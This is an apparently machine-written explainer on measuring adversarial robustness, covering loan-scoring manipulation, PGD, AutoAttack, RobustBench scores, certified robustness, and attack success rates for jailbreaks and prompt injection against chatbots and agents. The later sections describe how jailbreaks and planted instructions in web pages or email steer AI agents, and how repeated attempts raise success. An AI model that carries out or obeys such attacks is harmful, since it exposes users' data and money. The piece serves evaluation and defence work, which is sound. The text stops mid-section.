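# Measuring adversarial robustness and what the scores are worth to end users

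## What is adversarial robustness, and who relies on it?

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs. Researchers measure it by attacking the system under fixed rules and recording how often it fails. The result is usually a percentage, which people who never saw the test use to decide whether to sell, buy or trust the system.

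An *adversarial input* is an input that someone has altered or written on purpose to make an AI system fail. For example, a bank might use a machine-learning model, trained on past loans, to estimate from an application form whether an applicant will repay. A rejected applicant could turn their form into an adversarial input by raising the stated income a little and picking a different loan purpose from the menu. The model might then approve the loan, even though the applicant's ability to repay hasn't changed.

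Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, simulated this case with some 396,000 past loans from the American platform Lending Club. They trained three kinds of model and then altered the test applications, changing only details an applicant could plausibly misstate: income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance on revolving credit, the share of the credit limit in use, the purpose of the loan and the postcode. When the alterations aimed to make bad loans look good, the simplest model, a logistic regression, flagged about 15,900 applications per test run as likely defaults, down from about 17,200. This drop of 7 or 8% is modest but would matter to a lender.

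### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

How much to worry about such a result depends on what one assumes about the applicant. Security researchers call these assumptions a *threat model*. It covers the attacker's goal and knowledge, and the changes the attacker can make.

The applicant wants one particular wrong answer, an approval. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes this as an attack on integrity, because it makes a model's predictions serve the attacker's purpose. Other attackers try to disable a service or extract private data from it, and some act earlier, by adding false records to the model's training data. Testing with edited loan forms doesn't measure how well the bank's model withstands these other attacks.

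An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from *white-box access* to *black-box access*. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's internals, such as its structure and parameters, as could a former employee who left with a copy of the bank's model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, like someone who fills in the online form five times with five different incomes. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Three of the four attacks that Niewzwaag and colleagues ran are white-box. These attacks compute how to change each answer to shift the score fastest, which hardly any applicant could do.

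People can learn a good deal from outside, though. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. It used a smartphone app that imitated "digital credit" products, which score borrowers by how they use their phones. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app took them for high earners. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to adjust than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. When participants learned how the decision rule worked, the predictive performance of standard models dropped by 23% on average. Participants stood to gain small cash rewards rather than loans, so the experiment is better evidence that people respond to a scoring rule than of how often real borrowers do.

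The last part of a threat model, the allowed changes, is the hardest to settle for a loan form. Image research has a simple rule that the attacker may alter pixels as long as the picture looks the same to a person. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, explain why this rule does not carry over to tables. A form has no overall look to preserve, and many of its fields are categories or whole numbers. An attack program written for images can therefore produce an invalid application, with two loan purposes selected at once or one only fractionally selected.

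A more natural measure is what a change costs the applicant. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) groups the fields of a loan application by this cost. Changing an email address or the hour of the application takes negligible effort. Income forms its own group, and changing other fields would require forged documents or a permanent change in the person's status. Applicants can also change their scores from outside credit agencies through "credit piggybacking", joining the account of somebody with a better record. The attacker's gain in the paper's model is the amount of the loan, so a forgery that isn't worthwhile for a small loan may be worthwhile for a large one.

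Researchers who study the same kind of decision still set different limits on what an attacker may change. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) uses 1,000 German loan applications with 20 fields each. It freezes four of them (credit history, personal status and sex, other debtors or guarantors, and age) and assumes that human investigators mainly check ten, including the purpose of the loan. Niewzwaag and colleagues let the purpose change freely. Two of their attacks can also shift each permitted number by up to a tenth of its range, a limit known as the *perturbation budget*. In the raw data, annual income runs from zero to 8.7 million dollars, with a median of 64,000. A tenth of that range is 870,000 dollars, so whether the budget allows only a small lie about income or an absurd one depends on how many extreme incomes the researchers removed first.

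### Stable in what respect, and against what?

Inputs also change when nobody is attacking. Clerks mistype figures, and a recession can shift incomes across a whole region. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual division between adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation, and natural robustness, which concerns noise and shifts that arise on their own.

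The loan experiment shows why one figure cannot represent both. Niewzwaag and colleagues also flipped a share of the answers at random, to roughly imitate corrupted data. All three models then predicted *more* defaults, whereas the targeted changes had made them predict fewer. Targeted attacks cost the lender money, while random corruption partly hurts good borrowers whom the model now flags as likely to default. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, helped a great deal against the attack used in training and its close relatives, but much less against random corruption.

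A change to an input is not necessarily adversarial just because someone made it to influence the score. A person might pay off a credit card before applying for credit for that reason, but they really do owe less, so a model that changes their score in response has made no error. Björkegren and colleagues similarly note that exams may lead students to study, which is a form of "gaming" that everyone wants.

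The statement that a model is robust is incomplete. Tamponi and colleagues ask that it also specify robustness *of what* (the behaviour that has to stay stable) and *to what* (the changes that behaviour has to withstand). A popular first definition, that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output, specifies neither, and a model that approved every applicant would satisfy it because its output never changes.

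Which aspect of a model's performance needs to be robust depends on which mistakes do the most harm. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a children's video filter, where hiding some harmless videos is better than letting a harmful one through. In lending, a missed default typically costs more than turning away a good borrower, so Niewzwaag and colleagues put most weight on how many defaults a model still catches. A creditworthy applicant would care more about being wrongly turned away. What the model needs to be robust against also depends on its use. Deliberate attacks matter a great deal for a self-driving car and perhaps not at all for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

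Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, combine the answers into what they call a *robustness claim*, a statement that a named system will keep a stated behaviour, under stated conditions, to a stated standard. For the bank, such a claim might read, with invented numbers: "The scoring system still flags at least 70% of the applicants who go on to default, when applicants overstate their income by up to 10% and see only the final decision." Unlike the word "robust" on its own, this claim has specific parts, each of which a reader can dispute.

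### The model and the system around it

Anyone claiming robustness has to specify whether they mean the model or the whole system, because a model rarely works alone. The model is the trained component that scores a loan application, and the system is everything that turns that application into a decision, including the model, the web form, the software that passes data along, the query to a credit agency, the rules about payslips, and the loan officer who reads the file.

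A model can be more or less robust than the system around it. An inflated income may fool the model and then fail at the payslip check, which is why the German loan study counts the attention of human investigators as part of the attacker's problem. On the other hand, if the application form accepts unlimited applications, a patient applicant can keep trying until one fools even a fairly robust model. Owotogbe and colleagues list failures between components among the main difficulties in auditing robustness, since a test of the model alone can miss them. The Lending Club figures describe models alone, and a lender's losses would depend on checks that the experiment did not include.

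### The people who rely on the figure

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, names two of the parties. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's table of the Act's definitions, a *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring system is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer. A bank that builds its own is both. The provider stands to lose customers and, in some cases, to pay a fine. A deployer such as the bank stands to lose money on loans that are not repaid.

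Everyday users also rely on adversarial robustness. In the bank, the user is a loan officer, who may have to answer for a decision based on a manipulated score. With a chatbot or an AI agent, the user is an ordinary customer, who can lose private data or money if the system follows someone else's instructions.

An *affected person* is someone about whom a system helps to make decisions, and who may never operate it, such as a loan applicant. According to the Act's preamble, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a credit score affects a person's access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications. Honest applicants also have a stake in robustness because, as Niewzwaag and colleagues note, people who exploit a model's weaknesses put honest borrowers at a disadvantage.

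Finally, an assessor judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The assessor may be an outside auditor, a public authority or the bank's own risk department, and it risks its credibility if it vouches for a system that then fails. How much an assessor can find out depends on access. In addition to white-box and black-box access, Owotogbe and colleagues describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, data and the developer's internal test results.

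Credit scoring is also among the AI Act's *high-risk AI systems*, which face the law's strictest duties short of a ban. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan alongside software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in surgery. From 2 December 2027, credit scoring systems must meet these duties, which include a high level of robustness. The category depends on a system's use rather than its technology. Annex III, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, covers systems that evaluate creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A bank could therefore run two similar models on the same application form, one to score the applicant and one to detect fraud, and only the scoring model would count as high-risk under that provision.

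### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Chatbots take text as input, so they have no form fields to falsify. Two kinds of attack on them need separate names and are easiest to tell apart by who attacks whom.

In a *jailbreak*, the user attacks the model's safeguards with a prompt meant to extract something the model is supposed to refuse. If it works, the user gets what they wanted, and the harm falls on the provider or on outsiders. In a *prompt injection*, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page, an email or a document that the model reads while working on the user's behalf. Willison, the programmer who coined the term, described a 2024 case in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger used an ordinary web page to steer an AI agent that was operating a computer for its user. A provider may worry most about jailbreaks, but somebody who lets an agent read their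 mail has more reason to ask about injections, and jailbreak scores don't measure resistance to those.

People use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" in different ways, so a reader has to check which attacks a published figure counts. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His own definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires a developer's trusted prompt to be mixed with untrusted text, so it also covers a user who subverts an application through its input box. Vassilev and colleagues separate "direct prompting attacks" from "indirect prompt injection", which is close to the distinction drawn here. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used security catalogues, OWASP's list of risks for language models and MITRE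 ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. Pillar Security sells this sort of protection itself, but it fairly warns that a product sold as "prompt injection protection" may cover either attack or both.

### From spam filters to images

Research on adversarial robustness began with spam. At a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning spam filter could be used to defeat another by working out which words to add to a message to get it through. The same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described how spammers defeated simple filters by padding their messages with innocent words. This setting was closer to the loan application than to most later research, because the attackers were real, wanted money, and cared little whether a reader noticed the extra words.

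For some years, many researchers hoped that more complex models, including neural networks, would resist attack. By 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues had shown how to attack such models using their gradients, the same kind of calculation that developers use to train them. At the end of that year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that deep neural networks misclassified images with changes too slight for a person to see. Silva and colleagues credit them with the term "adversarial examples". Research on the subject then grew very fast. Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,354 references on it between 2021 and July 2024. Much of that work studied images and measured the size of a change by the distance between the original picture and the altered one.

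## How is the robustness of a classifier turned into a number?

A *classifier* is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. Most ways of measuring robustness come from research on image classifiers, where the standard test is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, such as ships, trucks and frogs. Its test set contains 10,000 images, each 32 by 32 pixels. A classifier's *clean accuracy* is the share of these images that it labels correctly when they are unaltered.

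*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter every image within a perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255. Each pixel has three values between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8. That is about 3% of the full range, which usually leaves the picture looking much the same. This budget limits the L∞ ("L-infinity") distance, which is the largest change to any single value. The main alternative is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, which combines the changes across the whole image. Under an L2 budget the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

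An image counts towards robust accuracy only if *every* allowed change leaves its label correct. For *n* test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, a classifier *f* and a budget ε:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big]$$

Testers have to search for altered images that the classifier gets wrong, because there are too many to try them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 17 settings (from 8 below the original to 8 above), the number of possible images has almost 3,800 digits.

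### Searching for the worst change

The usual description of this search comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here *L* is the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ stands for the model's parameters. In the inner half, the maximum, an attacker looks for the allowed change δ that most increases the loss on a given image. In the outer half, the developer adjusts the parameters to keep the average loss low even under these worst changes. Solving both halves together is adversarial training. To measure a finished model, an evaluator leaves the parameters alone and works only on the inner half.

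The standard tool for the inner half is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It works like this:

1. Start from the original image plus a small random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each colour value, the direction that would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has gone beyond the budget back to the limit. This is the "projection".
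5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then check whether the model's label is wrong.

Steps 2 to 4 fit into one line, where α is the step size and Π is the projection:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The name is slightly confusing, since the attacker is climbing. Raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model with increasingly strong attacks, all with a budget of 8. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after a single large step along the gradient, 50.0% after seven smaller steps, and 45.8% after twenty. The model's robustness was the same each time, so the scores fell only because the attacks searched better.

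An attack gives only an *upper bound* on robust accuracy. If the search finds a change that flips the label, the model has definitely failed on that image, but the search may miss such a change even when one exists. A score of 45.8% therefore means that the true figure is 45.8% or lower.

It is hard to tell from the attack alone how much lower the true figure is. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that PGD comes close to the worst case. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They conceded that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that such a search would almost never find.

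The score also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. The figures above come from white-box attacks. When the team computed the altered images on an independently trained copy of the model and tested the original on them, accuracy under seven-step PGD was 64.2% instead of 50.0%. When the copy had no adversarial training, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below clean accuracy. A developer could honestly report any of these numbers for the same model and budget, so a robust accuracy figure is of little use unless the report names the attack and the attacker's level of access.

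### AutoAttack: four searches with fixed settings

PGD leaves several choices to the tester, including the step size, the number of steps and the loss. A developer testing their own defence can choose badly without meaning to, and the result will flatter the model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed these choices. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every model:

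- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps twice as large as the budget, checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising, and halves the step when progress stalls, resuming from the best image so far.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss. Some models are so confident that the usual loss becomes flat and its gradient vanishes, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. The replacement uses a ratio of differences between the model's scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on it. The attack aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
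- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces an error, instead of the most damage within the budget. It also tries nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, reads the model's scores and keeps the changes that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining them matters because an attack can fail completely on one model and work well on another. On one defence with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB changed no labels, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. All four together reduced it to 18.50%.

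Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness, and in all but one case got a lower score than the original paper reported. They call it a minimal test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. It is still the usual choice six years later, though its parts are not equally useful on every model. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reports that FAB and Square Attack found nothing on its models that the two APGD attacks had missed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out as ineffective and tests on a quarter of the images, which raises its scores by about half a percentage point. Two "AutoAttack" scores may therefore come from slightly different tests.

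### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard, based on AutoAttack, to track which defences work. The leaderboard normally admits only models that give the same output every time for the same input and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradients harder to use without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard also accepts results from *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any accepted attack.

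As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The attacks made it misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise got right. An ordinary model on the same leaderboard gets 94.78% of clean images right and 0% under attack. A perfect score may be out of reach, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would no longer give about a tenth of the attacked images their original labels.

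*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher figure, listing MeanSparse as the most robust model with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. That robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack alone. An adaptive attack lowered it to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the model second. AutoAttack's score was only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as PGD's was before.

Two newer results also exceed the leader's 73.71%, but neither is on that version of the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack for a model with a different architecture. The model would lead the table if its score held up against adaptive attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a model that behaves randomly, tested with a version of AutoAttack made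 for such models. The leaderboard excludes random models, and the two scores are not directly comparable.

A percentage also means little without its dataset and budget. Bunzel averaged the models on RobustBench's four main lists:

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
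| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories, compared with ten in CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has a thousand and uses larger photographs. The ImageNet models do better under attack than the CIFAR-100 models partly because their attackers are only allowed to make changes half as large.

### Proofs in place of attacks

A better attack can always lower a score, so attacks alone never establish a minimum. A minimum can come from *certified robustness*, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated budget alters the model's output. The share of test images that a model labels correctly with such a guarantee is a lower bound on its robust accuracy.

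One way to get the guarantee is formal verification, in which a program analyses the network itself. A common method lets each colour value in the image vary anywhere within the budget and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could take. The result is a range for each category's score. If the score for "ship" must lie between 2.1 and 3.4, and no other category can score above 1.9, then no attack within the budget, including any not yet invented, can change the label "ship".

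If the ranges overlap, the model may still be robust, because the ranges widen from layer to layer and come to include combinations of values that no actual image could produce. Exact methods can settle these cases by splitting the problem into smaller ones, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

When verification works, it gives a narrow range for robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and a score under attack of 32.64%. The true value must lie between them, a gap of 40 images in 10,000. But this network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The choice on CIFAR-10 is therefore between a modest score that is nearly exact and a much higher one that a future attack may reduce. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein describe a model with a proved robust accuracy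 of 93.32% and a score under attack of 93.96%.

A proof can also be wrong if the verifier, the program that produces it, has a bug. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) notes that a benchmark made for checking verifiers revealed bugs in three established ones.

*Randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues made practical in 2019, gets its guarantee without analysing the network's internals. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the model label them and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one and the vote can't change by much.

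The mathematics turns the vote into a distance. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the winning label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No change with an L2 length below *R* can alter the winner, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives about 2.33 and −2.33, so with noise of 0.5, *R* = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius drops to about 0.64. More noise increases the radius for a given vote, but it makes the copies harder to recognise, which narrows the vote's margin. Since the system estimates the probabilities from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high confidence. It also covers only the vote, so the underlying model may still be easy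 to fool on a single image.

Whether an L2 radius of 1.16 is large depends on the size of the image. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, this radius covers every change to a CIFAR-10 image that alters each value by no more than about 5/255. It doesn't cover the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, because changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers a uniform change of less than 1/255, although it still allows quite large changes to a few pixels.

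### How often do random changes cause failure?

All of these measures treat a single bad change as a failure, however many others are harmless. *Probabilistic* measures estimate how common the bad changes are. The tester draws changes at random from a stated distribution, such as one that makes every change within 8/255 equally likely, and counts how often the label is wrong. The score for an image might be the share of changes that leave the label correct, or a pass if at least 99% of them do.

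Estimating the failure rate from random changes takes little compute, needs only black-box access, and allows the results to be analysed with ordinary statistics. If 10,000 random changes cause no error, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. If the true rate were one in a million, the same test would find nothing 99 times out of 100, but an attack that follows the gradient might reach the failure in a few steps. A low failure rate is therefore reassuring about camera noise or dust on a lens, but it is weak evidence of robustness against someone who is looking for inputs that cause errors.

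McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, use probability differently. They average a model's performance over changes of different *sizes*, weighted by how likely each size is:

$$R(s)=\int f(s,\delta)\,p(\delta)\,d\delta$$

In this formula, *f* is how well system *s* works under changes of size δ, and *p* is how likely that size is. The change at each size can still be the worst one an attack finds. *p* is difficult to know because few operators have a record of how hard people try to fool their systems. The paper's default is to give all sizes equal weight.

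### The distance to the nearest failure

A fixed budget makes models easy to compare but loses information. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) gives the example of a model that withstands every change just short of the budget and another that withstands nothing, which both get a robust accuracy of 0%. In practice, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so its results hardly distinguish them.

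The *minimum adversarial distance* of an image is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. The average over a test set is the mean adversarial distance. An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distance, since the nearest failure can't be further away than the one the attack found. The attack has to stop as soon as the label changes, or it will continue to the largest change allowed and give a needlessly large distance. Siedel and colleagues found that several attacks in a popular software toolbox were unsuitable for this reason.

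A robustness score also depends on what counts as an error. Siedel and colleagues count any change from the model's original answer as an error. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with two that check the model's answer against the truth. The definitions nearly agree when the model is accurate and the changes to the image are small. They disagree on images that the model gets wrong from the start, which have a distance of zero under a truth-based definition.

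The same team tested a set of photographs at several resolutions and found that attacks on larger images needed less average distortion to reach a given success rate. A model's mean distance on thumbnails is therefore a poor guide to its robustness on full-sized photographs.

The CLEVER score estimates a lower bound on the distance, without running an attack. If the correct category leads its rival by 2 points, and the lead can shrink by at most half a point per unit of change, then no change smaller than 4 units can alter the label. That maximum rate, or slope, is hard to find, so CLEVER samples many points around the image, groups them into batches and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study rare events such as record floods, to these values to estimate the steepest slope anywhere nearby.

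Because the method relies on a sample, it can miss a steep spot. Siedel and colleagues stress that it gives no guarantee, and in their tests it fell short of expectations. McCoppin and colleagues cite work in which models with misleading gradients got good CLEVER scores, yet attacks still succeeded against them. The score is best treated as a rough estimate.

Plotting accuracy against budget is more informative. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests its models at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 to see how quickly their accuracy drops. With enough budgets, the results form a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls towards zero.

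### Ten images and two models

Suppose we know the exact minimum distance, in steps of 1/255, at which two classifiers mislabel each of the same ten images. Model A mislabels one image before anyone alters it, another at a distance of 2, and the remaining eight at 9. Model B labels all ten unaltered images correctly, but mislabels four at a distance of 3 and the other six at 20.

| Budget, in steps of 1/255 | Model A | Model B |
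|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | 80% | 60% |
| 9 | 0% | 60% |
| 12 | 0% | 60% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

At the usual budget of 8, model A is 80% accurate and model B is 60% accurate. At 12, model A's accuracy is 0%, while model B's is still 60%. Model B also has the better clean accuracy and the larger mean distance, 13.2 steps against 7.4, counting model A's mistake on an unperturbed input as zero. The area under each model's accuracy curve equals its mean distance, so averaging over all budgets favours model B too.

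The ranking can reverse again if the score ignores accuracy that is too low to be useful. McCoppin and colleagues point out that nobody will use a system that performs too badly, so they give no credit for accuracy below a minimum that the operator chooses. With a minimum of 50%, the areas remain 7.4 for model A and 13.2 for model B. With a minimum of 70%, model B gets no credit from a budget of 3 onwards, so its area shrinks to 3.0 while model A's stays at 7.4. They found a similar effect in real CIFAR-10 models. With a 70% minimum, training against larger changes made the score worse, because the models gained accuracy only where it was already too low to count.

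All of these calculations are correct, but they describe different attackers, so choosing a metric means choosing which attacker matters. Clean accuracy measures performance with no attacker. A budget of 12 represents an attacker willing to make more visible changes than a budget of 8 allows. An attacker who needs only one failure and can pick the image will choose the one that needs the smallest change. That change is zero for model A and 3 for model B. On robust accuracy, model A is the better choice only against an attacker whose limit is from 3 to 8 steps per colour value.

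## How is the robustness of chatbots and agents scored?

A perturbation budget suits photographs because a small enough change to the pixels leaves the picture looking the same. In text, however, adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. In a jailbreak, the attacker also writes the whole prompt, so there is no original for it to resemble. The same is true of a prompt injection on a web page that the attacker owns.

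The outputs are also harder to check. An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but many of a chatbot's possible responses fall between refusal and compliance, such as a stern warning followed by half of the requested instructions.

Instead of a distance, a test of a chatbot or agent needs four things:

- a set of goals, which are the things an attacker wants the system to do, such as forwarding a user's private messages
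- a set of attacks, which try to make the system do them
- a judge, the person or program that decides whether each attack succeeded
- a rule for combining many attempts into one score.

The usual score is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked items on which the judge marks the attack as successful. An item may be a single response or a goal that the attacker tried to reach 200 times. Lower is better, unlike with robust accuracy. As with images, though, a good score may only mean that the attacks were weak.

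### What counts as a success?

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not always reproduce the success rates other researchers had published for their attacks. One reason is that the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count a success whenever the model doesn't explicitly refuse. Others require a real attempt to respond, or a response that achieves the harmful goal. A rambling, useless response counts as a success under the first definition and a failure under the last. The StrongREJECT benchmark of 2024 addresses this by also rating how specific and convincing a response is.

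The MLCommons judge, a set of language models working in stages, gives most responses two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimisation" measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives information that would materially help someone carry it out. In nine of the benchmark's eleven categories of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. This covers a response that condemns a crime but gives working instructions for it, as well as one that praises the crime without giving practical help. In the other two categories, privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts. General background that anyone could look up scores 1 for enablement, which doesn't make a response unsafe.

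### One attempt or a hundred?

The simplest combining rule is to attack each goal once and report the share of successes. But attackers can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^k$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that every attempt fails.

The choice of *k* can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A has a 2% chance of yielding each time it receives any harmful request. System B always yields to the same 10% of harmful requests and never to the rest.

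| Attempts at each request | System A: requests that succeed at least once | System B: requests that succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 10% |
| 15 | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

The first row matters most for a casual user, whose assistant might come across a single planted instruction in a month, and there system A is five times safer. The last row matters more for a company whose support agent reads email from anyone, because an attacker can send the agent a hundred versions of the same message. System B is much safer in that row. In practice, *k* depends on how many attempts the operator would let through before noticing. Like the perturbation budget for images, *k* limits how much the attacker may do.

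The hundred attempts in the table all pursue the same goal. An attacker who would accept any of a hundred different goals would do better against system B. If the attacker tries ten different requests once each, there is about a 65% chance that at least one is a request system B always complies with. The same ten requests have an 18% chance of producing at least one success against system A.

The formula also needs the value of *p* for each goal separately. With system B's average of 10%, it gives near-certain success after a hundred attempts, but the true figure is still 10%. Real systems lie somewhere between A and B. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its Claude Opus 4.6 model. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time in one attempt and 78.6% of the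 time within 200. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 independent attempts would have succeeded almost every time. Testers therefore have to make the repeated attempts, because they can't calculate the result from the one-attempt average.

Some researchers use *k* for nearly the opposite rule. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returns "harmful" in *all* of *k* repeated verdicts, which filters out successes that depend on a lucky verdict. Moving from one verdict to ten lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, and the rate for one attack fell from 96% to 80%. Under the "at least one" rule, more attempts can raise the rate but never lower it. Readers therefore can't interpret a figure labelled "*k* = 10" without knowing which rule produced it.

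### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

The industry consortium MLCommons published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. The benchmark covers single-message text attacks by someone with black-box access and excludes longer conversations, images and agents.

The benchmark tests eight *open-weight* systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and none of the leading closed models. Maple and colleagues ranked the eligible systems by downloads over the previous month and took at most one per company in each of two size classes. Three are in the smaller, "accessible" class, which covers systems with up to 31 billion parameters: Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The larger five are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

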